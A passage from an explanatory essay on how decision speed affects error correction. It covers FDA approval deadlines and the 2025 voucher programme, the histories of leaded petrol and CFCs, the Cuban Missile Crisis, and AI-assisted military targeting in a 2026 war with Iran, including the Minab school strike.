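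Clark Nardinelli and other FDA economists pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter accepted some of them, admitting that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures, which show severe problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The gap shrank from nearly fivefold to threefold. A few warnings could change it that much because only about two dozen of the drugs had severe problems.

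The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and measured more kinds of problems. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 (247 in the analysis of safety alerts), it compared those approved in the deadline month or the month before with all the others. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, whether the drug had priority status, and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. Most of the results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and for rare events an odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

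| Later event | Drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with other drugs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| End of sales of one dosage form, often for commercial reasons | 1.54 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

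The ranges are wide, especially for withdrawals, so the evidence for more safety problems is much stronger than the evidence for seven times as many withdrawals. The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been difficult ones that would have had more problems whatever the timetable. The researchers tried to account for this by matching similar drugs, and the link mostly held, but they acknowledge that such data cannot rule out every other explanation.

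Further evidence points to haste. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having too little time at the end of a review, when the agency consults outside advisers and writes the warnings on the label. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted advisory committees less often about drugs under the deadline system than about earlier ones. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern where no law set a date. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved in those rushes have more serious side effects, including more deaths. It seems unlikely that this is because difficult drugs happen to be ready for approval at those times.

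The problem seems to be requiring reviewers to finish by a certain day, whether they are ready or not, rather than speed itself. The "other" drugs in Carpenter's comparison include some that the FDA approved well before the deadline as well as some that it approved long after. Kelsey had a deadline too, but she could restart the clock by finding a real fault.

### Whether faster review was worth it

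Deadlines could cause some bad approvals and still do more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to estimate both the benefit and the harm. They valued earlier access to drugs at $18 billion to $31 billion for companies and consumers together, and converted this into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that the law cost at most about 56,000 years of life, on the worst-case assumption that it was to blame for every drug that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons.

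On these numbers, the benefits of faster approval are at least three times the harms. But the researchers calculated the years of life gained by converting from money, without counting patients who lived longer. They based the estimate of harm on voluntary reports of side effects to the FDA, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that such reports miss a large share of cases.

Vioxx shows how much that could matter. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, a figure the FDA disputed. If one in ten of the lower number died, and each lost ten years of life, this one drug would account for 88,000 lost years, well above the supposed maximum for all the drugs together. But only the harm that a slower review would have prevented counts against speed, and nobody knows how much that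 was, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline. The result therefore depends heavily on one or two disasters, since a single one can cancel the small gains from a hundred quick approvals.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much larger acceleration. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, created the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised selected drugs a review in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, or about six for drugs with priority. American reviews were already the fastest in the world by then, according to experts in an Associated Press report carried by PBS, so the old complaint about the drug lag no longer applied.

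To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as responding to a public health crisis, meeting a large unmet medical need, lowering prices or moving production to the United States. Companies could submit parts of an application early and had closer contact with reviewers. A council of senior officials then discussed the review team's recommendation, as hospital specialists discuss a difficult cancer case. In *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the FDA maintains that the drugs had to meet the same standards as any others and that the usual FDA centre made the final decision.

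Critics doubted that reviewers could do the same work in a fifth of the time. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told the Associated Press that such a review "just does not have scientific precedent" and that the FDA lacked the resources for it. The Covid vaccine is a partial precedent, but it received an emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than a full approval, and it had the agency's full attention. Bloomberg Law reported that Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the FDA's drug centre, thought the agency should aim for efficiency and work out which parts of a review it could shorten, instead of starting with a set number of months.

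Staff objected to who made the decisions as well as how fast they were made. Some reviewers of an obesity pill learned that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the timetable. RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, reported that officials worried the programme was illegal. Critics complained in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) that political appointees chose the drugs by an opaque process. RAPS also recounted a report by the news site STAT that the review team was not among the officials who voted on the first approval. If that is right, the agency excluded from the vote the people most likely to know of a fault, which is a greater loss than a few months of review time.

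Reviewers could still slow some reviews. In January 2026 the FDA delayed two after its scientists raised concerns, according to Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026). The drugs were Sanofi's Tzield, for diabetes, and Disc Medicine's bitopertin, for a rare blood disorder. One patient had died while taking one of these drugs. Reviewers doubted bitopertin's trial data and were concerned about the risk of abuse, and its review was delayed by two weeks.

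The programme also did little about the ordinary queue. The FDA's drug centre had lost nearly 20% of its staff (Star Tribune, *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*), and the agency as a whole had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A voucher moves one drug to the front, but with fewer reviewers, the drugs behind it may well wait longer, and again nobody can identify the patients affected.

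By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for inherited deafness and a pill for obesity. The first approval was on 9 December 2025, so none of the drugs has been on sale under the programme for a year. Vioxx was on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it, and it will take a similar time to learn whether these reviews missed anything.

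The programme may not last that long. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, and that career scientists had regained control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. The health department denies this and says the pilot is ongoing while the FDA considers comments from a public hearing in June. McGovern notes that one of the latest approvals, a drug for pancreatic cancer, did not go through the council. The FDA approved it about as quickly as it usually approves breakthrough cancer drugs, under rules that existed before the vouchers.

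## Leaded petrol and CFCs: slow harms and slower corrections

No American law of the 1920s required a company to show that a fuel additive or a refrigerant was safe before selling it, so people could only correct harms afterwards. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to invent two products that proved harmful. In December 1921 he found that tetraethyl lead stops engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment, and in 1928 he and his colleagues developed the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant. The United States ended the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles and the production of CFCs for most uses on the same day, 1 January 1996, although the public warnings about them had come half a century apart.

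### A seven-month study of a slow poison

Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, fourteen months after Midgley's discovery. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, had warned colleagues that lead dust might build up along busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, though it had no experimental data.

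In October 1924 workers who made the lead additive for petrol at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. The following April the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of a slower danger to everyone else. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

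Ethyl, the company that sold the lead additive, suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May. He then appointed a committee of experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They tested 252 men in Ohio for lead in their faeces and for abnormal red blood cells. The men included drivers and garage workers, some exposed to leaded petrol and some not. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, as long as regulations controlled how the fuel was distributed and used. Sales resumed that year.

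This was the kind of pause that supporters of slow decisions hope for, but it failed because the study was much shorter than the time the harm takes to appear. Leaded petrol had been on sale for less than three years, while heart and kidney disease from lead can take decades to appear. Unlike the two months of follow-up for the Covid vaccine, the committee's seven months bore no relation to that delay.

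More time might not have been enough, because the committee examined working men and the worst effects were on children. The committee did warn that wider use might create new dangers and that longer experience might reveal slow degenerative disease. It asked for the research to continue with public money, but Congress did not provide any.

### Forty years of research paid for by the sellers

Most American research on leaded petrol over the next four decades came from a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont funded. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He argued that everyone's body naturally contains lead, that people excrete most of what they take in, and that lead is harmless below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He expected anyone who wanted restrictions to show actual cases of harm. Kehoe found lead in Mexican villagers who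 lived far from traffic and took this as evidence that it was natural, but the villagers used lead-glazed pottery.

Kehoe's demand for proof became harder to meet as leaded petrol spread. Once almost everyone breathes the same exhaust, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison, a problem that also affects research on social media.

The geochemist Clair Patterson found the problem while measuring the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites. Surrounding lead contaminated his samples, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Patterson then lost research funding from both the oil industry and the Public Health Service, and in 1971 he was left out of a national panel on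 airborne lead.

The best-known evidence about children came from Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who used baby teeth as a record of past exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues compared 58 Massachusetts schoolchildren whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on IQ tests after the researchers adjusted for family differences. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning, so a doctor examining them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. In 1991 two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for the lead industry accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Investigators found errors but no misconduct, and later studies in several countries confirmed the link between lead and lower IQ.

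### How lead left petrol

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on lead in petrol on 23 February 1972, before Needleman's results appeared. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains that the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. Few scientists would support the proposal in public. The EPA issued its rule in 1973, and Ethyl sued. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1976, ruling that the agency could act against a serious risk before anyone had proved the harm.

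Protecting catalytic converters was another reason for the change. Lead ruins these devices, which most new American cars had from the 1975 model year to reduce other pollution, so the EPA also required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. That gave researchers the comparison they had lacked for fifty years, and in 1985 the EPA cut the amount of lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90%.

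Other countries took longer, and some of the delay was deliberate. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep their countries buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Estimates of the total harm are very large but rough. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben calculated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol, or about 2.6 each. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers had to infer earlier exposure from petrol consumption. Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield estimated in 2011 that removing lead from petrol prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide. They extrapolated largely from American data, so their figure indicates only the rough scale.

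### CFCs and a warning from theory

CFCs made refrigerators safer. Earlier models used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could kill people if they leaked. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some of the new gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam, and production grew by roughly 10% a year in the 1960s.

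The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also kept them in the air. According to Rowland (2018), most gases leave the lower atmosphere because visible sunlight breaks them apart, rain dissolves them, or they react with oxygen compounds. None of these processes removes CFCs. In 1973 James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, showed that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the atmosphere (*Physics Today*, 1995). He saw no conceivable hazard in this.

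The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gases would eventually go. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, they argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from most of that light:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

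A chlorine atom destroys ozone in a two-step cycle that leaves the atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, depending on the compound. If production continued at its existing rate, the amount in the air would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s.

The gradual growth of CFC production helped limit the harm. When production rises by 10% a year, it doubles about every seven years, so roughly half of everything ever made dates from the last seven. Most of the CFCs in the air in 1974 were therefore recent. If companies had reached the 1974 level of production in 1950, far more chlorine would have been in the stratosphere before anyone understood what it did there.

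### From spray cans to a treaty

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use, and cheap alternatives existed. But the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and industrial cleaning kept growing, and by the mid-1980s this growth had offset much of the reduction.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It worked on substitutes, but largely abandoned the research around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely, and did not resume it until 1986. Chemists could have spent those roughly five years preparing replacements. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists reported ozone losses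 over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

Some of the uncertainty came from the science rather than from industry. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16%. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4%, as chemists corrected their models. A government that followed the best science would have been less worried about CFCs in 1984 than five years earlier.

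In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified CFCs as the cause, but the hole also depended on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere, on whose surfaces chlorine changes into forms that destroy ozone quickly.

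Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced the results of the Antarctic flights that firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century, which would have let chlorine levels keep rising. But it provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to agree a full phase-out in 1990 and to bring it forward in 1992.

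### Why the second correction was quicker

| Step | Leaded petrol | Years after warning | CFCs | Years after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent public warning | 1925 | 0 | 1974 | 0 |
| First American limits | 1973 | 48 | 1978 | 4 |
| End of main American use or production | 1996 | 71 | 1996 | 22 |
| End of main use or production worldwide | 2021 | 96 | 2010 | 36 |

People usually attribute the quick response to CFCs to three things: a known mechanism, a small number of producers and available substitutes. The mechanism mattered most. Molina and Rowland could explain each step from a spray can to the loss of ozone, and other laboratories could test those steps without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Critics of leaded petrol knew that lead was poisonous but could not show what small doses did, and the industry ran most of the research that might have provided the evidence.

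The number of producers explains less. Even fewer companies made the lead additive than made CFCs, but that did not speed up its phase-out. Lead had substitutes too, since General Motors had found in the early 1920s that alcohol also prevents knocking. But the company could not patent alcohol, whereas DuPont expected to sell patented replacements for CFCs. Having few producers probably speeds up a correction only when they can profit from it, or at least not lose much.

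### What stopping production could not undo

The harm in the billing example ended when the office stopped sending wrong bills, but CFCs go on destroying ozone long after production has stopped. CFC-12, the common refrigerant, stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so around 60% of a release is still there after 50 years.

By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP (2022). According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. A full update is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Cassella's *NASA Confirms* (2026) gives the 2070s as the date for the ozone hole's recovery.

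The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and still expects recovery later this century. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories convert into other products, because experts in the 1990s thought that only about 0.5% of them would leak and that their use would decline. However, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6% and found that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If this continues, they expect the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions to be delayed by about seven years, from 2066 to 2073, based on their measure of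 chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere.

Atmospheric monitoring networks helped to reveal the leaks. Their measurements also exposed a clear violation in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2013. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. People were now looking for the harm, so they detected it in about five years, compared with more than forty the first time.

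### How typical the delays are

The European Environment Agency collected similar histories in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013). For example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999. In many of the cases, someone had given a credible warning decades before the authorities acted, so late detection was not the main cause of delay.

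When a company's call for more research delays regulation, the company keeps selling its product and the people exposed bear most of the risk. A tobacco executive described this strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." Such requests can be scientifically reasonable, which makes them hard for regulators to refuse. In 1972, the EPA avoided this problem by asking how much evidence was enough to justify precautions, instead of waiting for certainty.

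The agency chose cases in which action came late, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often early warnings turn out to be right. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms that critics of regulation had cited. They concluded that governments had regulated a nonexistent risk in only four of them. This suggests that needless bans are rarer than critics claim, though it doesn't show that the other 84 warnings were correct, since some were still unresolved and others had never led to regulation.

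### The luck of using chlorine

The warning about CFCs came in time partly because of their chemistry. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen (1995), who shared the prize with Molina and Rowland, considered what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead. Atom for atom, bromine destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as chlorine. Most chlorine in the stratosphere stays in harmless compounds until polar clouds release it, whereas bromine is active almost everywhere. Crutzen thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in every region and season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody had considered what industrial chlorine or bromine might do to ozone before 1974, and he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

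Industry used chlorine partly because it was cheaper and more plentiful than bromine. The makers of leaded petrol, who needed bromine to stop lead from fouling engines, had to extract it from seawater to get enough. But nobody chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer. General Motors and DuPont would have developed a bromine refrigerant at the same pace and through the same committees. A slower decision would not have prevented the harm, since even a cautious regulator in 1930 would probably have approved either gas because the tests of the time checked for toxicity and flammability.

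## Decisions of war: thirteen days in 1962 and AI-assisted targeting

Governments could still limit the damage from CFCs decades after production began, but nobody can undo a missile strike, so any correction has to come before the order to fire. Preventing a mistake in a decision of war therefore depends on how long people have to discover it before they act, and whether they use that time to look for it.

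### Six days of argument over Cuba

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He called his advisers together and secretly recorded them. The transcript of the first meeting, the JFK Library's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), covers 69 minutes. By the end, Kennedy was saying that they would certainly take out the missiles, but he left open whether to bomb other targets and invade as well. According to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Pentagon then began planning a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for ways to act without surprising America's allies.

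That evening Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, proposed a naval blockade as an alternative to bombing. Over the next few days the advisers learned more about the missiles and what an air strike could achieve.

| Date in October 1962 | New information | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Photographs show sites for medium-range missiles, apparently not yet ready | Air strike, possibly an invasion |
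| 18 | Further photographs show sites for longer-range missiles | Kennedy and many advisers lean towards a blockade |
| 19 | Analysts expect the longer-range missiles to be ready in six to eight weeks | The military chiefs still want a massive air strike without warning |
| 20 | The CIA reports that eight medium-range missiles are ready to fire | Kennedy chooses a blockade, with an air strike in reserve |
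| 21 | Generals expect a strike to destroy at most 90% of the known missiles | Kennedy confirms the blockade and announces it the next day |

The news of 20 October made a strike much more dangerous. *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, a chronology from JFK: The Last Speech, links Kennedy's decision to the increased chance that the Soviets would respond with nuclear weapons. The generals' estimate at the meeting recorded in *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Teaching American History, 1962) also suggested that a strike was dangerous, since any missile that survived could be fired at an American city.

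In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, considered this time essential. He believed that if the group had had to decide in 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which the whole crisis happens ten times faster, in 31 hours. At that speed, the six and a half days between the first briefing and the president's televised speech would shrink to about 15 hours.

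### Whether the time made the difference

Robert Kennedy is an imperfect witness. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to his own memoir, and the recordings contradict parts of it. History News Network describes him asking scornfully on 18 October whether a blockade had ever brought anybody down, and arguing a day later for eliminating the Soviet threat at once. He also objected to a surprise attack as a Pearl Harbor in reverse. But the recordings support his claim about the group better than his account of his own role, because they show the president's preference shifting from an air strike to a blockade within days.

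The military chiefs had the same amount of time and much of the same information, and they did not change their minds. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, argues that the outcome could have been very different under another president. The events of 27 October support this. A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and at first almost all the advisers wanted to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. In Robert Kennedy's account, his brother asked for proof that the plane had been shot down and warned about the "fourth and fifth step" of escalation. That evening the president sent Robert to the Soviet ambassador with a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles. President Kennedy had decided within hours to hold back, but he had already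 spent eleven days thinking about the consequences.

Waiting also had a disadvantage, because Soviet crews were preparing missiles while the Americans talked. An earlier strike would have faced fewer missiles that were ready to fire.

The delay probably helped most by giving Khrushchev time too. By 25 October he had decided to remove at least some of the missiles, according to JFK: The Last Speech. A surprise attack in the first week would have killed Soviet soldiers before he could reconsider.

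The participants learned only decades later how dangerous the first day's plan had been. At a conference in Havana in 1992, a Soviet general disclosed that his forces in Cuba had held short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Historians later estimated that they had about 100 of these warheads. The Soviets also had more than 40,000 troops on the island, roughly four times the American estimate. An invasion might well have started a nuclear war that nobody in Washington had expected.

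Kennedy's advisers learned none of this in six days of discussion. They chose the safer course without knowing the best reason for it, which is some evidence that taking time can protect people even from dangers they don't discover. But the blockade had its own hidden danger, because Soviet submarines near it carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, one captain came close to using his when American forces dropped depth charges meant as signals. By most accounts a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

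The Americans might have had more time if they had found the missiles sooner. The minutes of a 20 October meeting record that no U-2 photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, because of bad weather and a wish to avoid triggering the anti-aircraft missiles (JFK: The Last Speech, *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, 2026).

### When the decision has to take minutes

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires its own missiles once it detects an attack, before the incoming ones can destroy them. After the military has detected and assessed the launch, the leader might have ten minutes to decide whether to fire.

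Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. He reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alert.

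It is uncertain how close this came to war. Russia has since maintained that a launch would have required confirmation from several sources, so Petrov's report alone could not have started a war. If so, a rule made in advance provided some of the protection that a longer discussion could not. It would still have been far better for his superiors to receive a correct report than to question a mistaken one at a tense time in the Cold War.

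Countries can also deploy their nuclear weapons in ways that don't force leaders to decide within minutes whether to launch. Missiles on submarines are hard to find and would probably survive a first strike, so a government that relies on them can wait to see whether the reported missiles arrive.

### Thousands of targets

In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American military used AI to speed up much smaller decisions. Its main targeting program is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one screen. It ranks possible targets and recommends which unit and weapons to use against them. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

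American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the opening assault nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq.

That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. These figures do not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many people work at once and the military prepares some targets in advance. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to preselected lists for the opening strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), calls the time available for review "exceedingly small" but gives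 no number.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who had used Lavender, a program that marked men in Gaza as suspected militants, during the war there. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, which is the best-known figure for the speed of AI-assisted targeting. The Israeli army replied that such programs were only tools and that analysts had to check every target independently.

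The American military also emphasises that people decide. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in March, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). In the same statement he praised AI for doing in seconds what had taken hours or days. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons. It set no minimum time for that judgement and did not cover programs that recommend targets to people.

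Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. Someone reviewing a target for a few seconds on a single screen has the authority to refuse it but may have no way to check whether they should.

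### The argument for speed

Armed forces want to decide quickly because their enemies can act while they deliberate. A mobile launcher can fire a missile and drive away, so an attacker who takes two hours to approve a strike will hit an empty road and face the same launcher again. DefenseScoop reported that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and missile attacks by 90% by the second week of the war. The figures do not separate the effect of AI from that of thousands of bombs, but they show why a commander would be reluctant to slow down.

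Speed can also save lives without anyone firing a shot. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by an American air force officer, reports that AI cut the time it took to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had about seven minutes to identify the approaching aircraft. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's own system showed it climbing. A computer that quickly made the correct data obvious could have given the captain a reason to hold his fire.

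Faster information leaves more time for judgement only if commanders don't use the time saved to attack more targets. Feldstein thinks the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with victory. O'Connor recounts that by July, Cooper had reported that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November.

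### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The building had once belonged to a naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The American military's target data still labelled the school a military site.

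An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. This part of the failure happened because a slow institution had not corrected its own records.

Haste then removed a chance to catch the error. The databases carried warnings that information about many Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", two sources told CNN (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's earlier reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that analysts under pressure updated mobile targets such as missile launchers first. Some of the remaining entries were ten years old. The naval base could not move, so there was less reason to hurry over this target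 than over a launcher.

How much AI contributed is disputed. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. But in September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had found excessive reliance on AI. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The accounts are compatible, because people made the original error and then trusted Maven to catch it.

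An extra day would have helped only if someone had used it to compare recent photographs with old ones. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had added checks of this kind in recent years, including the use of several intelligence sources and teams that advised on nearby civilians.

### Learning from a strike while the war continues

An inquiry into a mistaken strike can prevent the next one if its findings reach commanders in time. CCTV reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the attack on the school. Two stages of the standard damage review, finished within a week, also indicated American responsibility. By then American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, and when investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, the total was around 13,000. If other entries were as outdated as the one for the school,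 most of the strikes that relied on them had already happened.

CNN found that the military had still not ordered the third and most thorough stage of the review by early July. One official said an independent investigation had replaced it, and the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years. Other sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information. As of 26 November, 271 days after the attack, the Pentagon had still not published the findings.

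An earlier case took even longer to emerge. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two farm workers and maimed a third, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's part only years later.

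Shabibi also reports that civilian deaths from American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* points out that policy changes contributed to the rise. The figures therefore cannot show the software's own effect.

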